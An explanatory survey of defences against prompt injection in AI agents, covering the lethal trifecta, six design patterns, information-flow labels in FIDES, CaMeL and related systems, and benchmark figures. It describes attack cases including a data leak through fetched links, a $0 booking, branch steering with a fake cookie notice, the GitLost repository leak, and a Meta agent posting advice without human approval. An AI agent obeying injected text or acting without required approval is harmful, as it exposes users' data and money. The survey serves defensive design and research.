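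An agent that can open only certain web addresses can still leak private data. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that the links on fetched pages were enough to leak a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic stopped the tool from following them.

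Another reply is that models may become resistant enough to injection that agents can safely have all three capabilities. Anthropic argued this in August 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code, whose auto mode replaces most requests for human approval with automatic checks. Willison reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Attempts within one scenario are probably related, so the uncertainty is larger. The result also applies to coding, not to support tickets. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such mode could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of its job. Meta's rule allows for such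 progress because it applies only until detection becomes reliable, but neither company has established how much evidence would be enough.

A second objection is that an agent can do harm without leaking anything. The security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent with dummy customer data, and its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how a simple prompt injection got the agent to book a trip for $0. The lethal trifecta doesn't cover this, but Meta's rule does, because the agent changed a price. Neither rule covers a read-only agent that misleads a colleague, for example by reporting that a thief has proved their identity. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from its rule and classes it as a less serious result of prompt injection.

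Bad advice can still have serious results. According to HackerNoobTips (2026), a tutorial site, one of Meta's internal agents posted faulty advice on a company forum in March 2026 without human approval. The events that followed exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. The site describes a mistake by the agent, not an attack, and Meta does not claim that its rule prevents such mistakes. Meta's diagram of the rule originally labelled some pairs of properties "safe". After readers objected, Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule was a minimum and not sufficient for security.

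The dangerous combination can also arise partway through a session. An employee might have an agent read a supplier's website and an hour later connect it to the customer database and an email account. The website's text is still in the context window, so the agent now has all three capabilities, even though no single step looked dangerous. Willison warns that MCP encourages users to mix tools this way, and that a vendor can't protect users who combine the tools themselves.

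Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted text to harmful action. For example, an agent could research a question on the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. For new connectors, Meta suggests that tools could carry labels showing which of the three properties they involve, so that the application can allow a call, refuse it or request approval. This is a proposal, not an existing feature of MCP. Without such checks, the decision often falls to individual users. Copilot Cowork, for example, loads skills automatically from a folder in each user's OneDrive, and PromptArmor notes that administrators have little oversight of them. A company can therefore approve the product without knowing what its employees' agents will later read.

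## Six design patterns that keep untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

Some agents need all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta, but their designers can still limit how much a stranger's message influences what the agent does next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. The team came from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and several other organisations.

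All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must have no way to call tools that could corrupt data or reveal secrets. Its output also shouldn't cause harm downstream, for example through a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent. In a commentary, Willison (2025) would assume that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything the model produces next, including its tool calls. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so a design that is safe under it doesn't depend on how often the model resists an attack.

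### Control flow and data values

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, write one step of an agent's plan as

*e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*)

where *a* is the action, *I* is what goes into it and *O* is what comes out. A plan is a sequence of such steps. The control flow consists of the actions, their order and the conditions under which they run, while the data values fill *I* and *O*.

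An injection can attack an agent's control flow or its data flow, so *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values those conditions depend on.

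Suppose the shop's employee says, "Save the new address from ticket 4417 in that customer's record." The application can set the steps before anyone opens the ticket: read it, extract the address, update the record. Nothing in the ticket can then add a refund or export the customer list. But the thief only wants a parcel, and can still redirect it by putting their own address in the ticket. This works even if control flow integrity is perfect, because the address is data and doesn't change the steps. The shop therefore needs another way to establish that the account holder asked for the change.

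### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into an action from a list the developer wrote in advance, and it never sees the action's result. Some entries can be templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. A simple design has a classifier reject messages that aren't about furniture. A customer can get around it by putting a furniture question and a forbidden one in the same message, because the classifier gives one verdict for both. The action-selector design instead keeps a list of acceptable requests. Software converts the customer's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of each listed request. One common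 measure is cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If a listed request is similar enough, the application runs it and sends the result straight to the customer.

The model doesn't read the shop's data, so instructions hidden there can't influence it. The customer's own text can still make it choose the wrong request from the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because every request on the list is presumably safe to run. That depends on checking the customer's identity, since cancelling an order is safe only if the order belongs to that customer.

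The pattern removes much of what makes an agent useful. The model can't use the result of one action to choose the next, and the chatbot rejects reasonable requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

### Plan-then-execute

Here the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. The results of those calls can fill blanks in later calls, but they can't add new calls.

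Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe, the user's boss. The plan has one call that reads today's calendar and another that sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. Someone who has hidden instructions in a calendar invitation can't redirect the email or cause a second one, but they can rewrite the message the boss receives. A false request from a real colleague's account, such as one to approve a payment, could do serious damage. The pattern therefore doesn't satisfy a strict reading of the principle, which also covers harmful output.

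The protection also depends on how much the plan specifies. If it only lists permitted tools, an attacker can combine them in unexpected ways. In another of the team's examples, a file assistant is only allowed to find and move files, but an injection could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan that fixes the order of the calls and their arguments makes such attacks harder. But some tasks can't be planned in this detail, because the next step depends on what the previous one found.

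Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves when a fixed plan prevents leaks, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The monitor is ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call. Let *L* be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by observing an agent's messages. The agent is relatively secure if

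*L*(agent) ⊆ *L*(reference)

In other words, the injection reveals nothing that the task wouldn't reveal anyway. An assistant that sends the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, even though it discloses private data, because the user wanted those times shared.

One of Dongol's theorems shows that, whatever its plan, an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted data, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. In practice, an agent that must reply after reading an email can't do so once the monitor has revoked its email tool. The theorem covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deletions.

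### LLM map-reduce

In map-reduce, an established method for large computations, a program processes many items separately (the map step) and then combines the results (the reduce step). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an agent that must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If a single model with an email tool read all the files, one malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker.

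In the map-reduce version, the application starts a separate model for each file. Each model receives one file, has no tools, and reports only whether the file is an invoice. The application then gathers the files marked as invoices, and another model writes and sends the email. The developer or the main agent sets this workflow before any model reads a file.

An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice and sent to the accounting department, but could have done the same by planting a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect whether any other file is marked as an invoice.

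This protection works only while the model with the email tool doesn't read the files. If it opened the chosen invoices to summarise them, hidden instructions could reach it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore allow the reduce step to use either ordinary code that tolerates tampering with individual inputs, or a model, provided software first checks that each input has a strict form, such as a number.

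The separation rules out tasks that require comparing documents in ways the developer didn't foresee. It can also lose information. In the team's example of a product recommendation tool, a separate model sorts each customer review into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A shopper who doesn't know the product may not think of the categories that matter.

### Dual LLM

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that Willison (2023) proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted data. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

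Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller inserts the actual email into a prompt for the quarantined model. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that it is ready. The privileged model has the controller display $VAR2 to the user, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

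Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of several fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is a valid category and pass it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues extend this to other strict formats. Their coding assistant reads outside documentation only after a quarantined model has reduced it to a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe, because 30 characters may be enough for a persuasive instruction.

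An injection can still change everything the quarantined model writes. If the user asks the agent to find an address in an email and send a file there, the attacker can supply the address, even though the privileged model never reads it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, counters this by tracking where each value came from. The displayed text can also deceive the user. Willison's example is a message that persuades someone to copy their own data and paste it into an attacker's website.

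The privileged model can't respond to content it hasn't received, so an email with an unexpected question may get a poor reply. The design is also harder to build. Willison called it "pretty bad" when he proposed it, partly because a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Code-then-execute

In this pattern, the model turns the user's request into a complete computer program before anything runs. For the schedule example, the program could look like this:

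```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = quarantined_model("Lay out as a list", events)
send_email(to=boss, body=text)
```

An interpreter then runs the program, and the model that wrote it never sees the calendar. As in plan-then-execute, an injection can change the body of the email but not the recipient.

A program can also contain loops and conditions. An assistant asked to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday doesn't know in advance how many there are. The program can search recent emails and meetings, compile a list and send one message to each person. But the recipients now come from the data, so an outsider who sends enough meeting invitations might get onto the list.

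An attacker can also influence which branch of a program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and whose program includes a branch for closing cookie notices. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice got the agent to click on it. The program ran exactly as the planner wrote it, but the attacker chose the branch. The team tried two safeguards, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and getting a second opinion from other models, but each failed against at least some attacks.

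An ordinary value, such as a price, can be enough to cause a loss. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop. The user names the recipient, but the agent has to look up the price online, and a page with a false price could make it overpay. A rule that checks only where the recipient's name came from would allow the payment.

### Context-minimization

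The context-minimization pattern mainly defends against the user's prompt, which may be malicious or contain harmful text the user pasted in. The model first turns the prompt into a narrower request, such as a database query. The application then removes the prompt from the context window before the model writes its answer.

At the furniture shop, the model would still see the request it issued and the result, but not the customer's message, so instructions in that message can't make the answer include a malicious link. The team also gives the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot looks up the current offers, and the system removes the customer's message from its context before it writes the quote.

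Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, and its protection depends on what remains in the context window. In the team's example of a medical chatbot, the application deletes the patient's message but keeps the model's summary of the symptoms, which might still carry hidden instructions. A stricter version deletes the summary too, and another allows only fixed fields for symptoms. The pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the records the query retrieves. It also prevents the answer from taking account of details that appeared only in the user's message.

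| Pattern | What it protects | What an injection can still change | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The choice of action, from anything the tools return | Which listed action the user's text selects | Any use of results, and requests nobody listed |
| Plan-then-execute | The choice and order of tool calls | Values such as the body of an email | Steps that depend on earlier results |
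| LLM map-reduce | The workflow and all other documents | The result for the attacker's own document | Unplanned comparisons between documents |
| Dual LLM | The model that can call tools | Everything the quarantined model writes | Reactions to what the data contains |
| Code-then-execute | The steps and conditions in the program | Values, and through them which branch runs | Responses to events the program didn't anticipate |
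| Context-minimization | The final answer, from the user's prompt | The query or summary made from the prompt, and answers based on false records | Details that appeared only in the prompt |

### A database agent through four designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers business questions from a company's databases, such as how salaries are distributed in one department. The agent retrieves data with SQL queries and writes Python programs to analyse and chart it. The attacker may be the person asking the question or someone who can write to the database.

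The first design gives the agent full access to the databases and lets it run any Python code. The agent queries the databases, reads the results, and revises its queries and code until it judges the answer good enough. Employees who don't know SQL can use this design, but a hidden instruction in any record the agent reads could make the agent change data or run harmful code.

In the second design, the model writes the SQL and Python without seeing any query results, and only the generated code handles the data. The team labels this plan-then-execute, although the description fits code-then-execute better. An instruction stored in the database can no longer reach the model, but the model also can't tell whether the results answer the question. If a query returns an empty table because someone spelled a department's name differently, the agent won't notice. The person asking can still attack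 the model through the question itself.

The third design runs the Python code in a sandbox, so harmful code can't reach production systems or outside servers. The team reports that the sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful. But the agent's answers and charts still leave the sandbox and can contain information the person asking shouldn't have.

The fourth design adds checks on the models' inputs and outputs. Asking a person to approve every transfer is impractical, because every question and revision adds more requests. Automatic classifiers scale better, so the design again relies on the kind of detection that the patterns were meant to replace. It uses this detection to cover the user's own question, the route that fixing the code in advance left open.

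### Weaknesses conceded in the ten case studies

The database agent is one of ten applications that the team analyses, usually starting with a naive design and ending with a stricter one. For seven of the ten, the team acknowledges that the last design still has a weakness.

In three of those seven cases, the attacker can still affect how the system treats their own item. A malicious file can end up in the wrong folder, a review can make its product look better, and a job applicant can get the model to overstate their experience. An attacker can still tamper with the text of the email assistant's reply, for example by hiding private data in it with invisible characters. A user of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines can get the model to leave out relevant passages of the leaflet, such as the warnings about who shouldn't take the drug.

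These five weaknesses concern data values or the content of answers. The other two, in the database agent and the coding assistant, are more serious because an attack that gets past the checks could influence the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this unlikely for the coding assistant if the format is strict enough.

The remaining three applications are the furniture shop's chatbot, a booking assistant and the medical chatbot. The team lists no remaining weaknesses for the last design of each, but they may still have some. A hotel can presumably still lie in its description to get a better rating from the booking assistant, and a patient can still report false symptoms. All ten analyses also rest on reasoning about designs, because the team didn't build the applications and measure how well attacks worked against them.

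### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot express

"Handle ticket 4417" is hard to turn into a fixed plan because what needs doing depends on the ticket's contents. The employee would have to read the ticket first and give a more specific instruction, or a quarantined model would have to sort it into one of several categories, each with its own plan. A human would have to handle any request that doesn't fit a category.

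Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. Xiang and colleagues, a team led by NVIDIA researchers, give examples where a fixed plan fails even without an attacker. In one, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing system, but the supplier has retired the address the agent planned to use. An agent with a fixed plan would keep repeating the failed call instead of reading the new documentation and adjusting. In another, a coding agent has to repair failing tests, and each repair changes what it needs to do next. A plan can include branches for a few expected problems, but nobody can list every error in advance.

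*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. Without any defence, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL, which fixes its program in advance, stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. Tool Filter, which selects the permitted tools at the start, completed between 2% and 8%. DRIFT, which plans first but lets a model approve changes, completed 30% with GPT-4o and reduced successful attacks to under 1%.

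Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require a change of plan, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't mean that fixed plans are useless for business. The AgentDojo test has the opposite bias. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning, so a defence that forbids replanning loses little there. A company has to find out how many of its own tasks need replanning. Li and colleagues also warn that their attacks are weak against the newest models, so their attack figures are less informative than their figures on completed tasks.

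Fixed plans can handle more tasks than these results suggest if the planner prepares for more situations. Foerster and colleagues had their planner write programs for computer tasks without seeing the screen. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each program was fallback steps that never ran. With large commercial models, the protected agent kept up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five separately written programs worked. With a single program per task, it kept about 28%.

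Other researchers allow some information to flow back to the planner. Xiang and colleagues propose that a model judge each change of plan from a structured description, without seeing the raw text that prompted the change. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent that can act. Changing the limit on hint length adjusts the balance between safety and usefulness. In tests, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks, but it has no formal guarantee.

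### The patterns in products

Google's Chrome browser uses a design related to the dual LLM pattern. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic blocks it and the agent has to plan again. Google Cloud describes the same critic as part of Chrome's automated browsing for businesses.

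Parker credits the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for Chrome's design. But while the planning model in Willison's design never sees untrusted data, Chrome's reads web pages and, as Parker acknowledges, is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Reading pages lets the agent respond to what it finds, but it makes safety depend on the critic's judgement and Chrome's other safeguards. The critic has less information than the planner and might approve a harmful action that looks like part of the user's task.

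The code-hosting company GitHub restricts what an agent can change instead of planning each step. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes its Agentic Workflows, which automate chores such as correcting documentation and writing tests. While the agent runs, it can read the project but can only queue proposed changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks the queue against limits set beforehand by the person who set up the workflow. These limits cover the kinds and number of changes allowed, for example at most three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text.

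GitHub doesn't present this design as one of the six patterns, but it follows a similar principle. Untrusted text can influence the order in which the agent reads and works, but it can't add a kind of change that the workflow's author didn't permit. The content of a permitted change is still a data value, like the body of the email to John Doe. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a critical flaw in Agentic Workflows. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an outsider without an account on the project could obtain data from private repositories by posting a single issue in a public repository. Limits on the kinds and number of changes were not enough to prevent this.

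### Whether general-purpose agents can have guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific applications, and they designed their patterns for such agents. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They also recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

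Later work mostly supports them. Dongol had to exclude agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan made before the first untrusted read and therefore no reference agent to compare them with. Xiang and colleagues want general-purpose agents that can replan, but they accept that using a model for security decisions rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require a lot of effort. They note that human assistants also make mistakes, such as falling for phishing emails, but still avoid clearly absurd actions.

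The comparison with human assistants is the best argument for deploying an agent without a guarantee. A company might reasonably accept a low measured failure rate for an agent that sorts meeting notes. The comparison is weaker for an agent that makes payments, partly because one text can mislead many copies of the same model, whereas human assistants differ from one another.

The claim is also an unproven expectation based on how current models work, and "general-purpose" is a matter of degree. Foerster and colleagues' agent handles browsers, spreadsheets and email programs, yet is guaranteed to run only the actions in its program. This restriction makes it fail many tasks, and an attacker can still influence the program's values and branches. The claim seems strongest in a narrower form: if untrusted text can freely determine an agent's next action, only a limit outside the model can guarantee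 that the action will be harmless.

A fixed plan is guaranteed to keep untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions only if the software around the model works correctly. Dongol's theorems assume, for example, that a trusted interpreter runs the plan and that the model can't skip or alter its steps. A developer who later adds a convenient feature, such as showing the planner an error message that quotes the customer's ticket, could expose the planner to untrusted data without noticing.

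## Tracking where data came from, within one agent and between several

A fixed plan keeps ticket 4417 from adding steps to the agent's work, but the thief can still supply the address that the agent saves. To catch this, the application needs a record of the address's origin when the agent calls the update tool. Information-flow control provides that record by labelling data with its origin and permitted readers, and it checks the labels before each action. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published much of the underlying theory in 1976, and several research teams have recently adapted it to agents.

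### Labels for writers and readers

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records who could have written the data, and in its simplest form it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label records who may read the data, and it can be "public", "secret" or a list of permitted readers.

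When software merges two values, the result needs a label at least as strict as both. If *R* is the set of permitted readers and *W* the set of possible writers, the merged text *xy* gets

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)  and  *W*(*xy*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. If the lists instead showed who could have written each document, any of the four could have contributed to the merged text, so one sentence from an untrusted writer would make the whole text untrusted.

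A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context window, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped it. This rule is safe but often too strict. Costa and colleagues mention one attempt to loosen it, in which software looks for the messages that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those messages alone, and gives it their combined label.

Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if everything that went into it is trusted. Another allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy can't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal. If a company uses only the first policy, users can share private data on purpose, since only trusted text could have led to the sharing.

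For ticket 4417, the first policy would refuse the update because the address is untrusted. It would also refuse the update for every honest customer who sends a new address by ticket. The shop would need to get the address from a better source, such as a form that customers fill in after logging in. Even then, the label would show which account the address came from, not who was using the account.

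### Three emails and a Slack message

In one of the Microsoft team's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. A simple agent reads the emails straight into its context window. The user's request is trusted, but anyone can send an email, so the emails make the whole window untrusted. Every later tool call inherits that label, and the policy blocks the message even if all three emails are harmless.

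The team's own system, FIDES, keeps the emails out of the planning model's context window. It stores them in a variable and uses a separate model without tools to summarise them, as in the dual LLM pattern.

| Step | What the planning model sees | Label of the new value | Label of the planning model's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request | Trusted | Trusted |
| A tool reads three emails | The name of a variable | Untrusted | Trusted |
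| The separate model writes a summary | The name of a second variable | Untrusted | Trusted |
| The planning model proposes the Slack message | Its own proposal | Recipient trusted, text untrusted | Trusted |

The policy can now check each part of the call separately. It requires a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body, so the message is sent. As in the dual LLM pattern, hidden instructions could still falsify the summary. A stricter policy that also required trusted text would block the task.

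The confidentiality label can prevent legitimate sharing even without an attack. In its tests, the team treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If three colleagues each wrote to the user alone, only the user may read all three emails, so the confidentiality policy would refuse to send a summary of them to anyone else, including a manager entitled to see it.

### How CaMeL works

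CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe its parts and extend it in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

CaMeL combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns, so a planning model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The interpreter also attaches tags called capabilities to every value. These list the value's sources and permitted readers, so they serve as the integrity and confidentiality labels. Different parts of one record can have different tags. For example, a calendar event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, while the permitted readers are the user and the people invited.

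Policies are short Python functions. Just before each tool call, the interpreter passes the relevant function the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The function then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. One policy for a banking assistant allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source, so the interpreter refuses the change if the password came from an email.

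Dongol shows what the tags add with the example of an agent that answers an email while it has access to private notes. Without tags, an injection in the email can make the quarantined model copy the notes into its reply, and the plan then sends the reply. With tags, the reply counts as private because one of the model's inputs was private, so the interpreter never sends it. This protects the notes however the quarantined model behaves, but the sender gets no answer even when the model works as intended.

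Refused calls can leak information too, because an attacker who sees a call's arguments may learn what the notes contain. Dongol proves that, in this example, showing only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless. A company that displays or forwards error messages should therefore be careful about including the arguments.

### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before any tool runs. The planning model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time and can see some of the results. FIDES hides a value only if revealing it would give the context window a stricter label. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, which senders can write.

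Some tasks depend on hidden text. If a user wants the assistant to create a calendar event when an email contains a meeting request, the planning model's next step depends on whether any email contains one. FIDES can have the separate model check and restrict its answer to yes or no. The label then records the answer's type as well as its origin, and a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because it is too short to contain an instruction. An answer chosen from *n* fixed options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, or 3 bits for eight options.

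A small amount of information can still do a lot of harm. If the question is whether ticket 4417 asks for an address change, the thief needs only the answer "yes". The team tested a version of FIDES without these restricted answers because few of the test tasks needed them.

Costa and colleagues' confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when an account is overdrawn, the supplier learns something about the account just by receiving the email. The team decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing visible.

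Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Developers can use the labels without writing the tracking software themselves, but they must still decide which sources to trust and which calls to refuse.

### First results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent without policy checks. The checks provide FIDES's security guarantee, and with them on, no attacks succeeded. Without them, FIDES still reduced the number to 21 by hiding data in variables. Those attacks got through because the planning model could open a hidden variable and follow instructions it found there.

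Averaged over the four simulated workplaces, the checks reduced the simple agent's task completion from about 84% to 42%. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with the checks on. Its results improved with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, which handled the variables better.

The labels in this test were unusually good because the team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to work out for itself which fields attackers could use, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection.

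CaMeL's original evaluation also used AgentDojo. Two injections succeeded, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands's *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring software counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the agent made a payment following an instruction in a document.

### CaMeL with its policy checks off and on

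In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and 9 attacks three times, although some of the CaMeL runs with attacks didn't finish. "Endorsement" in the table means the agent's plan may relabel chosen untrusted data as trusted.

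| System | Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
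| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks stopped the few attacks that had got through, but it cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact percentages are very uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but the drop resembles the one in Microsoft's tests. Another system with similar policies also went from completing 15 of 21 tasks to completing 8 in AgentDojo's Slack workplace.

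Few attacks succeeded without the checks, partly because the plan was fixed and most attacks needed a tool call or file that wouldn't appear in a normal plan for the task. This was true of 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, so only the other 47 really tested the labels. Even so, two of CaMeL's five failures came from the group of 97. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, one tool at a time. The attacker could then choose the agent's actions without changing the plan.

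Randori always keeps its labels on. It first tests its program in a simulated copy of the world, where every tool result is safe to trust. If the program fails there, the model can read the error and try again without reading untrusted text. Only a program that works in the simulation runs on the real account. Randori decides what to endorse while it writes the program, before reading any outside data.

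Garby and colleagues built their own language partly because they found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a secret condition decides whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the change happens. If it doesn't, the variable still counts as public, even though its unchanged value reveals the condition. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside its label tracking, so each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated restarts could reveal all of it.

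For LLMbda, the team proved with the proof checker Lean that secret data can't influence public results, except by affecting whether a program finishes. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that a program fails to finish when it runs with two different secrets, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each visible result. Then

Δ ≤ (*p* + *q*) / 2

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 3%. A run counts as unfinished if a policy check stops it. The proof covers every program in the language, and endorsing untrusted data can't weaken this protection for secrets. But endorsing can let false data trigger a payment, which is how both successful attacks on Randori worked.

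### Checking the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so it may stop a task halfway, after the agent has changed some records. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any of it runs.

In one example, a program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of its possible states. The channel messages are untrusted, so the extracted address is too, and the label follows the address into the "recipient" field. The company's policy is

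AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every possible path". A program called a model checker finds a path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model and asks for a new plan. No tool has run at this point.

Rules can also cover a whole task. A company could require that whenever an agent opens an incident ticket, it later resolves the ticket or passes it to the response team. CaMeL's policies can't easily express this, because they apply to one call at a time. Whole-task rules also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In one test, a hurried user told the agent to isolate a computer without the usual approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan.

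CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans that the team wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The team chose the rules in this test to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce some rules that CaMeL can't, not that it is better overall. CaMeLoT can't check facts that become known only during the task, such as who currently has access to a shared file. It can reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo and leaves the other six to CaMeL's own checks.

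Checking earlier doesn't make the policies less strict. In a run of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, both systems blocked 17 tasks. Another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

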